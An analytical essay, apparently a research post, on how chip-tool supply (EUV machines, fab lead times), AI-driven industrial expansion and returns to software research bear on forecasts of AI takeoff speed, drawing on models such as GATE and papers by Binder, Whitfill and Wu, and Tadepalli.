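Some forecasters choose a path for compute or spending in advance and calculate AI progress from it. An early example is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates how much compute transformative AI needs by comparing it with the human brain and evolution. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, her best-guess version assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US output, and then grows by 3% a year.

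Effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year before that point and 0.26 afterwards, so the time needed to cross a gap of four OOMs rises from 11 years to 15. The slowdown comes from a limit on what developers can afford, so it would happen even if toolmakers could deliver any number of machines.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of progress, an AI system's time horizon. The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task would take a skilled human if the system can complete it with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while AI companies' compute also grew exponentially.

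Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, then in the long run

growth of the time horizon = c × growth of research compute

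where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too, because developers have less compute both for training and for finding better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. This relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are not much evidence, and for most of the comparisons they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks.

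The future path uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. It assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that FLOP per dollar improves as quickly as it did in 2018–2025. Compute on this path stays close to its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

If growth slows, AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them with an 80% success rate arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require happens after growth has slowed. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

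These delays are better evidence of when takeoff might start than of how long it would last, because the paper doesn't connect time horizons to shares of cognitive tasks. The paper also bases its path on one company's spending plans, not on an estimate of what chipmakers can produce.

We can use the formula with tool growth instead. In the paper's data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. Suppose AI has stopped gaining wafers from other products, each tool processes 5% more wafers every year, and chips deliver 30% more operations per wafer. If AI companies' compute grows as fast as the world's, we get:

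| Yearly growth in installed tools | Yearly growth in AI compute | Months for the time horizon to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5-fold | 20 |
| 25% | 1.7-fold | 16 |
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 12 |
| 100% | 2.7-fold | 8 |

If tool supply grows about 25% a year, as ASML's plans imply, progress would run at less than half its 2019–2025 pace. Toolmakers would have to double the installed base every year to bring progress close to that pace.

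That is a much larger effect than in the opening example, where software improved at a fixed rate regardless of compute, because in this model slow tool growth also slows algorithmic progress. The effect is only slightly smaller when the model accounts for human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The model excludes the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving software without more compute, in which case slow tool growth would not slow software progress.

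More recent data also cast doubt on a fixed link between compute growth and time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, although METR lowered some recent values by up to 20% in March. Meanwhile, new AI compute has grown much more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. If time horizons can grow faster while compute growth slows, they might also grow faster in a tool shortage than the formula predicts.

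### Do longer lead times slow everything down?

OpenAI's projections don't include a reason for compute growth to slow. Epoch AI gave one reason in its 2025 essay, which is that as companies buy more compute, they have to start projects further upstream in the supply chain, where each project takes longer.

| What the buyer has to do | Approximate compute investment | Estimated lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
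| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chipmaker substantially upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a chipmaker build an advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Most of the wait for a fab upgrade is for chip-making tools. Epoch estimates that an upgrade takes two years, including 12 to 18 months for new tools, largely from ASML, to arrive. The rest is spent installing them and reaching good production levels. Its estimate for a new fab is about three years of construction, plus time for permits and other preparation.

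From these figures, Epoch concludes that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch wrote the essay, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch thinks longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

The five-year delay is larger than one might expect. A trillion dollars is less than 100 times $15 billion, so adding a year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032. The date gets close to 2035 if the delays accumulate. For example, if the company expands 2.2-fold at a time and each expansion takes about four months longer than the last, five expansions take about ten years instead of five.

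This works only if the company waits for one expansion to finish before it begins the next. Epoch argues that investors will want to do roughly that. Nobody knows how much money larger models will earn, and a thousandfold expansion would be a ruinous mistake if the answer were too little. Investors are therefore more likely to pay for a smaller expansion, see what the resulting models earn and then decide whether to continue. (The essay calls GATE's prediction of an immediate $25 trillion investment dubious.)

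If investors don't wait, longer lead times have a much weaker effect. If a company orders 2.2 times as much compute each year as the year before, and every order arrives five years later, its deliveries also grow 2.2-fold a year. The delay could postpone the start of takeoff, but it wouldn't slow the growth of the company's compute during takeoff.

Epoch raises this objection itself. Better benchmarks, or reliable rules for predicting how much a larger model will earn, might let investors commit to the next expansion before seeing the results of the last one. It also accepts that companies can shorten lead times. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Governments could pay for a crash programme, and companies could apply for permits before they have the money to build.

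The essay treats the size of the effect as uncertain. It first uses a one-year increase in lead times for each tenfold expansion, but later compares increases of four and eight months. If the delays accumulate, the trillion-dollar cluster would be pushed back to about 2032 with four-month increases, or about 2034 with eight-month increases. Epoch still expects a slowdown because it doubts that anyone can shorten lead times enough to prevent one.

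The estimate for upgrading a fab also assumes that ASML has machines available on its usual schedule. By October 2026, its customers were expressing interest in orders for 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that ordered late could wait much longer than 18 months. But chipmakers that order three or four years ahead do so before they know how much revenue the next generation of AI will bring in, and their early orders give ASML and its suppliers more time to expand.

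## What if AI speeds up toolmaking itself?

In Davidson's 2023 model and in *GATE*, AI makes the world richer and chips better, but it doesn't increase how fast the chip industry can expand. This omission matters most towards the end of takeoff, when AI can do nearly all cognitive work, including that of engineers at ASML and its suppliers.

AI could change the pace of expansion in four ways, and the two models include only the first two.

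| What AI could change | Davidson's 2023 model | *GATE* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money for expansion | Yes, through a larger economy | Yes, through larger budgets |
| Design of better chips and tools | Yes, as more FLOP per dollar | Yes, as higher hardware efficiency |
| Labour in tool plants and fabs | Only as part of world output | Only as part of world output |
| Delay before new capacity works | No | No |

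In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of his research, Davidson expects that when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will speed up AI research and development by a factor of 1.3 on a conservative view, or 1.8 on a more aggressive one. He also lists reasons why takeoff might still last more than five years, including that new hardware researchers may need years of training before they can contribute, and that the chip supply chain is too complex to scale up quickly. In the model, AI can relieve only the first of these two constraints, by doing the research itself.

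### Greenblatt's objection to GATE

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of *GATE*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he couldn't tell whether the model let AI substantially change how fast companies build fabs. He suggested that AI might automate construction, or that very superhuman AI might bypass the existing supply chain, for instance with nanotechnology. As far as he could tell, Epoch had made "IMO fatal assumptions" on this and similar questions, which amounted to ignoring superhuman performance.

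Greenblatt had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it. He also thought *GATE* was better than earlier models at representing how AI revenue funds fabs. But when he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, it was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely, and he suspected no available setting would fix this.

He was right about the cost of expanding compute. The exponent and timescale in that equation stay constant however capable AI becomes. Suppose the planner spends enough to buy as much hardware in a year as already exists, at the default price multiple of 10. If AI cut the adjustment timescale from two years to 0.2, the same budget would buy 3.7 times as much hardware. A user can choose a shorter timescale, but it then applies from the first year, before AI could have helped build anything.

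Epoch deliberately kept the model simple. Potlogea and Ho explain that the more bottlenecks they added to make the results less extreme, the more they worried about forcing the model to give the answer they wanted, so they left the three additions switched off by default. They also note that critics find *GATE* both too optimistic, because it leaves out the robots that manual work would require, and too pessimistic, because it leaves out general productivity growth.

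This is a good reason not to keep adding constraints on growth to a model, but a weaker reason to hold an existing constraint fixed for decades while AI takes over the work of the people who build fabs.

### Two loops through hardware

In a 2025 paper, Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works, distinguished three kinds of intelligence explosion, driven by software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI researchers, who design better chips still. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and tools, which make more chips, which run more AI workers.

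The technology loop speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles chip performance. Suppose AI does all chip research, the number of chips is fixed, and research effort is proportional to computing power. If doubling cumulative research only doubles performance, yearly research also doubles, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If performance more than doubles, the next doubling takes less time.

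Davidson's estimate of 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of research easily passes this test. At that rate, the next doubling of research would take about one-eighteenth as long as the last, and no chip company could keep up. Research also needs experiments, and a new chip design speeds up research only after a fab has manufactured it. Davidson expects the 5.2 figure to keep falling, and the loop would stop accelerating if it dropped below one.

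The production loop's growth rate rises only if larger scale or better technology makes each factory more productive. If twice as many factories, robots and chips can build exactly twice as many new ones, the stock grows at a constant percentage rate, though that rate might be very high. Better tool designs would raise the rate, so the two loops can reinforce each other.

History gives a reason to doubt that this would make growth explosive. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that the semiconductor industry has used better hardware in its own work for decades, and has outgrown the world economy, without growth becoming explosive. But throughout that period people did the research and ran the plants, and the industry could not add workers by making more chips. The record therefore shows that better computers for human engineers were not enough, but it is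 weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did the engineering.

In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth may be stronger in physical industry than in software. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build factories and more robots without people, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss a case for doubling times of a week. Equipment that takes months to assemble, such as an EUV machine, couldn't double in number every week, so such growth would need production methods that don't yet exist.

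### How fast can factories copy themselves?

The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work but technology otherwise stayed as it is.

Binder uses US input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. Suppose the economy had only one industry, which owned $100 of machinery and made another $100 of it a year. If it used up $40 of this output as materials and $10 to replace worn-out equipment, it could add the remaining $50 to its equipment and grow 50% a year. With many industries, Binder finds the mix that grows fastest when the economy reinvests everything.

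With full automation, today's working hours and no delays, the continuously compounded growth rate is 0.56 a year, a doubling every 1.2 years. If every plant ran around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, the rate would be 0.79. According to Binder, a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar, also for full automation, is similar.

Delays reduce the rate less than one might expect:

| Wait for equipment | No wait for buildings | One-year wait for buildings | Two-year wait for buildings |
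| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Half a year | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

These waits are averages per dollar spent. Builders pay for a project gradually, so Binder counts the average wait as roughly half the construction time. A two-year wait therefore corresponds to a four-year project. Even if every building in the economy took as long as a slow fab, output would still double in about a year and a half.

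Binder's preferred estimate allows for short delays and for costlier mining and energy. It gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year with round-the-clock work, or 0.32 (doubling every 2.2 years) if people consume a good part of the output. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that the true rate would probably be higher, because companies would redesign production once labour was nearly free. The third part of his series explains that today's methods economise on expensive workers and have to make room for them.

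The economy would first have to build up its machinery, metal and construction industries, which are small today. The second part finds that energy output, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double after full automation if plants run around the clock and construction delays are realistic. The next doubling takes roughly half as long. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed this up, because the capital goods industries can't expand any faster. In *GATE*, by contrast, more investment always speeds up expansion.

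Binder's tables group lithography machines with other industrial machinery, so a shortage of EUV mirrors would not show up in them. In the comments on the first part, one reader thought that leading-edge chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling rather than the first. The reply was that chips are a small share of the capital required and that the industry can compensate for long lead times by producing more, though there might be a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips might be much easier to scale up than those that need EUV.

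The share of capital is a poor guide here, since a cheap part can limit production of an expensive product if nothing can replace it. The amount of computing power each AI worker needs matters more. Binder assumes that one server with eight graphics processors can replace over a hundred workers. Replacing 100 million workers would then take about 770,000 servers, drawing some 9 gigawatts. At Patel's ratio of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, about 32 machines could print those chips in a year, fewer than a tenth of those in service. If each AI worker needed a hundred times as much computing power, printing the chips would occupy every EUV machine installed at the end of 2026 for more than nine years.

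Binder takes his figure from an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. In his August article, he claims that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier table, where raising the cost of robots and the amount of computing power tenfold cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

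According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output also can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, gear units that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, though that is 30 times current output.

Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because we can know the maximum growth rate without knowing whether anyone will organise the economy to reach it, or whether a shortage of a single machine will hold growth back.

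### Ten times the productivity, the same delay

A simple model makes it easier to separate the effect of AI labour from the effect of shorter delays. It is only an illustration. Suppose each unit of capacity starts k new units a year, and each new unit begins working τ years later. If growth is steady, its continuously compounded rate r satisfies

r = k·exp(−rτ)

The exponential term appears because the units that begin working today were started τ years ago, when the industry was smaller. The faster the industry grows, the smaller it was then relative to today, so a delay slows growth most when the industry is growing fast.

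| New units started per unit of capacity (k) | Two-year delay | One-year delay | Six-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 2.65 |

With a two-year delay, raising k from 1 to 10 multiplies the growth rate by only about 2.6. At the higher rate, the industry was one-ninth its current size two years earlier, which cancels most of the productivity gain.

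In the first row, a two-year delay and a k of 0.35 give growth of about 25% a year, roughly what ASML plans for installed EUV machines. Treating that plan as the most the industry could do favors the bottleneck view, since ASML also worries about building too much. Halving the delay would raise growth to only 31%. Making the industry ten times as productive, with the delay unchanged, would raise it to 114%. Both changes together would raise it to about 209%, roughly tripling the stock of machines every year.

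At today's pace, then, the number of projects the industry can start matters much more than how long each one takes. The delay becomes important once AI makes a faster pace possible, and it also matters at the beginning, because no project that AI starts can help until it is finished. The next table begins with 100 units growing 25% a year, and AI raises k tenfold at the start of year one.

| End of year | No help from AI | Ten times k, two-year delay | Ten times k, one-year delay |
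| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 156 | 156 | 547 |
| 3 | 195 | 547 | 1,691 |

With a two-year delay, AI adds nothing to the stock for two years, then more than triples it in the third. The jump is so large because the whole industry starts ten times as many projects overnight, which no real industry could do. But in a three-year takeoff, the timing matters more than the eventual growth rate.

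### Can AI make mirrors faster?

A Samsung engineer who develops AI for a US fab argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that the gains may be small. He estimates that if AI did all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed, the capacity to make advanced chips would grow 17% to 18% a year, compared with a projected 14% without such AI.

He mainly argues that many steps take a fixed amount of time. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and the machine then needs testing and calibration. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and each step can affect later ones in ways that engineers don't fully understand. A small change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. AI could analyse the defects almost instantly,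 but the fab would still have to run the next batch of wafers to see whether a fix worked. Getting a new leading-edge process to work well has usually taken one to two years of such trials.

He thinks AI could save three to six of the 18 to 38 months it takes to build a fab, through better planning. He expects little from humanoid robots, because machines already handle the wafers in advanced fabs and people mostly do maintenance and repairs. By making fewer mistakes than people, robots might raise output by less than 1%.

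The engineer calls the 20% to 30% improvement in the growth rate "ultimately a guess". He has deployed AI in fabs for more than three years, so his account of the physical steps is worth taking seriously, but his growth estimate is less convincing. ASML's plans already imply faster growth in installed EUV machines than he expects with superhuman AI, although his figure covers all advanced chip capacity. He also applies his estimate to the next two or three years, when few fabs started after such AI arrives could open, so it is of little use for predicting growth in the fourth year.

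The slow steps he lists also explain less than they seem to. With a two-year delay, growth of 14% a year corresponds to a k of about 0.17, and removing the delay would raise growth to just under 19%. So concrete, assembly and testing can't be the main reason growth is slow, because an industry could cure ten slabs of concrete or assemble ten machines at once. Something else must be stopping it from starting more projects.

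Skilled labour is one possible limit, but the engineer partly agrees with the optimists about it. He cites a forecast that American chip factories may be unable to fill 39% of their technician jobs by 2030, but he doesn't expect the shortage to last, because entry-level training takes 8 to 10 weeks, a full qualification takes two years, and AI could improve the teaching. Binder goes further, arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That may be too simple for optics workshops, where new staff would need time to learn. But AI instruction should shorten that time, and Forethought's first phase, in which AI directs human workers, needs no robots.

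Working around the clock would help fabs less than it would help the rest of the economy, since EUV machines already run about 90% of the time. It could help more at suppliers whose workshops close at night.

Specialised suppliers are a better argument for small gains. ASML can't ship a machine without its mirrors, so the supplier that expands most slowly limits how fast tool output can grow. Suppose AI makes everyone in the chain ten times as productive except for one irreplaceable supplier, whose productivity only doubles. With a two-year delay, tool growth would rise from 25% to 42% a year, compared with 114% if that supplier also became ten times as productive. Growth is also slower if suppliers expand one after another, because the delay is longer. With a k of 1, increasing the delay from two years to four cuts the growth rate from 0.43 to 0.30.

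Optimists would reply that AI engineers could focus on that supplier, by redesigning the machine to need fewer of the supplier's parts, teaching other firms to make them, or building a second workshop next to the first. For the first doubling or two, copying a workshop that already works seems easier than inventing a new one. Qualification should also be quicker when a chipmaker copies a process it already runs, though redesigned scarce parts would need new tests.

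The two sides disagree most about construction. Binder thinks robot crews could build factories in three to six months, and mentions that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. A car factory is a poor comparison for a fab, which needs cleanrooms and machines that can take longer than that to arrive. The engineer's estimate is too pessimistic, because it assumes that AI mostly improves schedules and leaves out what companies might do if labour were nearly free and each month of delay were very expensive.

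He says he would change his mind if, for example, AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would require output to grow about 75% a year, while the expansions ASML has planned or is studying would bring output to about 110 machines in 2028. Even a smaller rise would be a sign that AI was easing the limits on production, if it was unexpected and came without new plants.

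### How much of this could happen during takeoff?

In the previous section's example, takeoff across four orders of magnitude lasted 5.7 years with tools growing 25% a year. Suppose AI makes toolmakers more productive on the first day of takeoff, and tool growth moves to its new steady rate after the delay.

| What AI changes | Tool growth after the delay | Length of takeoff in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
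| Nothing | 25% | 5.7 |
| One supplier doubles its productivity, the rest gain tenfold; two-year delay | 42% | 5.5 |
| All gain tenfold; two-year delay | 114% | 4.8 |
| All gain tenfold; one-year delay | 209% | 4.0 |

Even these effects are probably too large. At the start of takeoff, AI can do only a fifth of cognitive tasks, so a tenfold gain on the first day is very unlikely. A gain that came halfway through would have much less time to take effect. Binder's estimates begin at full automation, where Davidson's takeoff ends, and the first doubling of energy output comes about four years later. If both sets of estimates are roughly right, AI would speed up toolmaking mostly after takeoff, when the extra machines would determine how many copies of a fully capable AI the world could run.

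## Does tool supply matter if better software is enough?

A better algorithm raises the output of every chip already in use. If AI became good at finding such algorithms, it could raise effective compute by several orders of magnitude before a fab ordered today produced its first wafer. A takeoff model could then be roughly right about takeoff even if its estimate of how many EUV machines ASML can ship were badly wrong.

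Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become. *GATE*'s default cap is 10,000 times 2025 efficiency according to its parameter table, but 100,000 times according to the accompanying text. Users can set the cap anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times. Epoch's arguments that large gains remain include a comparison with the human brain, which performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, twelve orders of magnitude less than Davidson's guess for training AI that can do every cognitive task. Epoch also argues that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, so four more seem more likely than not. Even under the 10,000-fold cap, software could improve just enough to cross the gap of four orders of magnitude in Davidson's central case without any new chips.

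*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. These range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for everything developers do to improve a model. At threefold a year, the rate the paper uses, crossing four orders of magnitude takes 8.4 years, and at tenfold it takes four. But research staff and computing power were both growing fast in the years these estimates cover, so neither rate would necessarily continue if the stock of chips were fixed.

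### When software progress speeds itself up

Suppose AI does all software research and the number of chips is fixed. Whenever the AI finds a better algorithm, the same chips can run more AI researchers, and the larger team looks for the next improvement. But the easiest ideas get used up first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

The returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, determine which effect is stronger. The previous section applied the same test to chip designs. Progress accelerates if this number is above one, because each round of progress adds more research capacity than the next round needs, and slows down if it is below one.

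The table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, which is an invented figure, and that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the useful work they do.

| Returns to research | Second doubling takes | Efficiency gain after two years | Years to gain four OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 5-fold | 5,000 |
| 1 | 6 months | 16-fold | 6.6 |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 38-fold | 3.3 |
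| 2 | 4.2 months | Over 10,000-fold | 1.7 |

With returns of 2, software would gain four orders of magnitude in about the time it takes to build one fab quickly. With returns of 0.5, chips would have to provide nearly all of the growth.

### Most estimates are close to one

In *GATE*, software efficiency S grows at a rate of

θ × S^(−φ) × (research input)^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research speeds things up. The returns to research are λ/φ, because that is how fast S can rise relative to research input without the growth rate falling. With human labour as the input, Epoch's values are 0.4 and 0.32, which gives returns of 1.25.

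With a λ of 0.4, doubling the number of researchers also speeds up progress by only 32%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. At these values, each doubling takes just 5% less time than the one before, and four OOMs take 4.8 years instead of the 3.3 in the table. So returns above one can still produce a fairly gradual acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading labs. He compares this with estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

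| Estimate | Central value | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

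Epoch took its 1.25 from the work of Erdil and colleagues, as a rough figure across several kinds of software. Epoch considers the data on the chess program Stockfish by far the best in that work, and the estimate for Stockfish is the only central value in the table that is less than 1.

The choice of research input can also move an estimate across the threshold. Tadepalli counts only staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count the compute that labs use for research. They assume total research effort has roughly tripled each year, and get returns of about 1. Using their growth rate in Tadepalli's calculation lowers his estimate of returns from 1.07 to 0.84.

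A more serious problem for the software argument is that many past improvements seem to have depended on growing hardware. Tadepalli cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without individual innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The other changes improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years. If only that part of the progress could continue on fixed hardware, the returns to research would be around 0.1.

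That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

The returns to research measure how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support, but not whether those researchers can do the whole job. Tadepalli points out that standard growth models treat the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

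His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of AI researchers end up waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks. The same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks if only capability improves. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

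To measure capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still have to do. The resulting returns of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) easily meet the condition for capability, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of his 200,000 random draws. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are weak and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

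Cunningham and colleagues address the question with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That estimate is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point.

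But the effect of each point is probably increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The average over 16 points therefore doesn't rule out that the loop is already strong enough or soon will be.

### Research also needs experiments

AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, and many tests involve training a model. Better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more of these AI researchers, but they may not increase the number of useful experiments as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Moving the remaining 10% to this work would increase its compute by only a ninth.

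How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a lab to use 2% more compute per researcher. When the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a lab with plenty of researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research.

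The next table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if both start with equal weight.

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour can only double research effort. Software would keep improving, but more and more slowly, because effort would stay constant while ideas got harder to find.

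Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the test for acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, the returns to research must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed, the returns multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1, so returns of 1.25 would be enough only if that weight were above 80%. If the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of humans could have started an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

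### Two answers from the same 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu also estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compare changes in each lab's research compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the rental price of chips. The elasticity is high if labs used much more compute per employee as chips became cheaper to rent relative to wages.

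The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. But this estimate assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful for research however large the latest models are. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model, and the elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

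The two versions give different results because the price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. As operations became cheaper, labs bought far more of them per employee, which is what they would do if compute could replace people. But labs also spent a growing share of their money on compute even though near-frontier experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily use people instead.

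Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu say the first has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, and the answer changes completely.

The weakest data are on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The ratio therefore fixes in advance the number of possible near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs in the second version. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Even the 2024 figure is in doubt, because the 90% estimate for OpenAI implies about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently.

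The 2026 papers don't settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive and propose that labs randomly give some teams more staff or more compute and compare their progress. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, but he takes it from *GATE*, and it describes how well one research task can replace another.

If large experiments are essential, AI might still get around the limit by learning more from small ones. A lab that can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. The second version of the model holds this advantage constant, so it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. But if AI kept getting better at such predictions, it could use smaller and smaller experiments, and so run more of them on the same chips.

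### How much of this can the takeoff models show?

*GATE* uses money as the input to software research, and Epoch assumes that a 1% rise in spending increases research labour by only 0.35%. This lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 and the returns to research from 1.25 to 0.44. (The parameter table gives 0.0625 as the default for λ, apparently because someone swapped it with the lower end of the range.) The adjustment makes sense while developers have to spend the money on attracting scarce human researchers. Once AI can do the research, they could spend it on running more AI researchers, but λ stays the same in the model.

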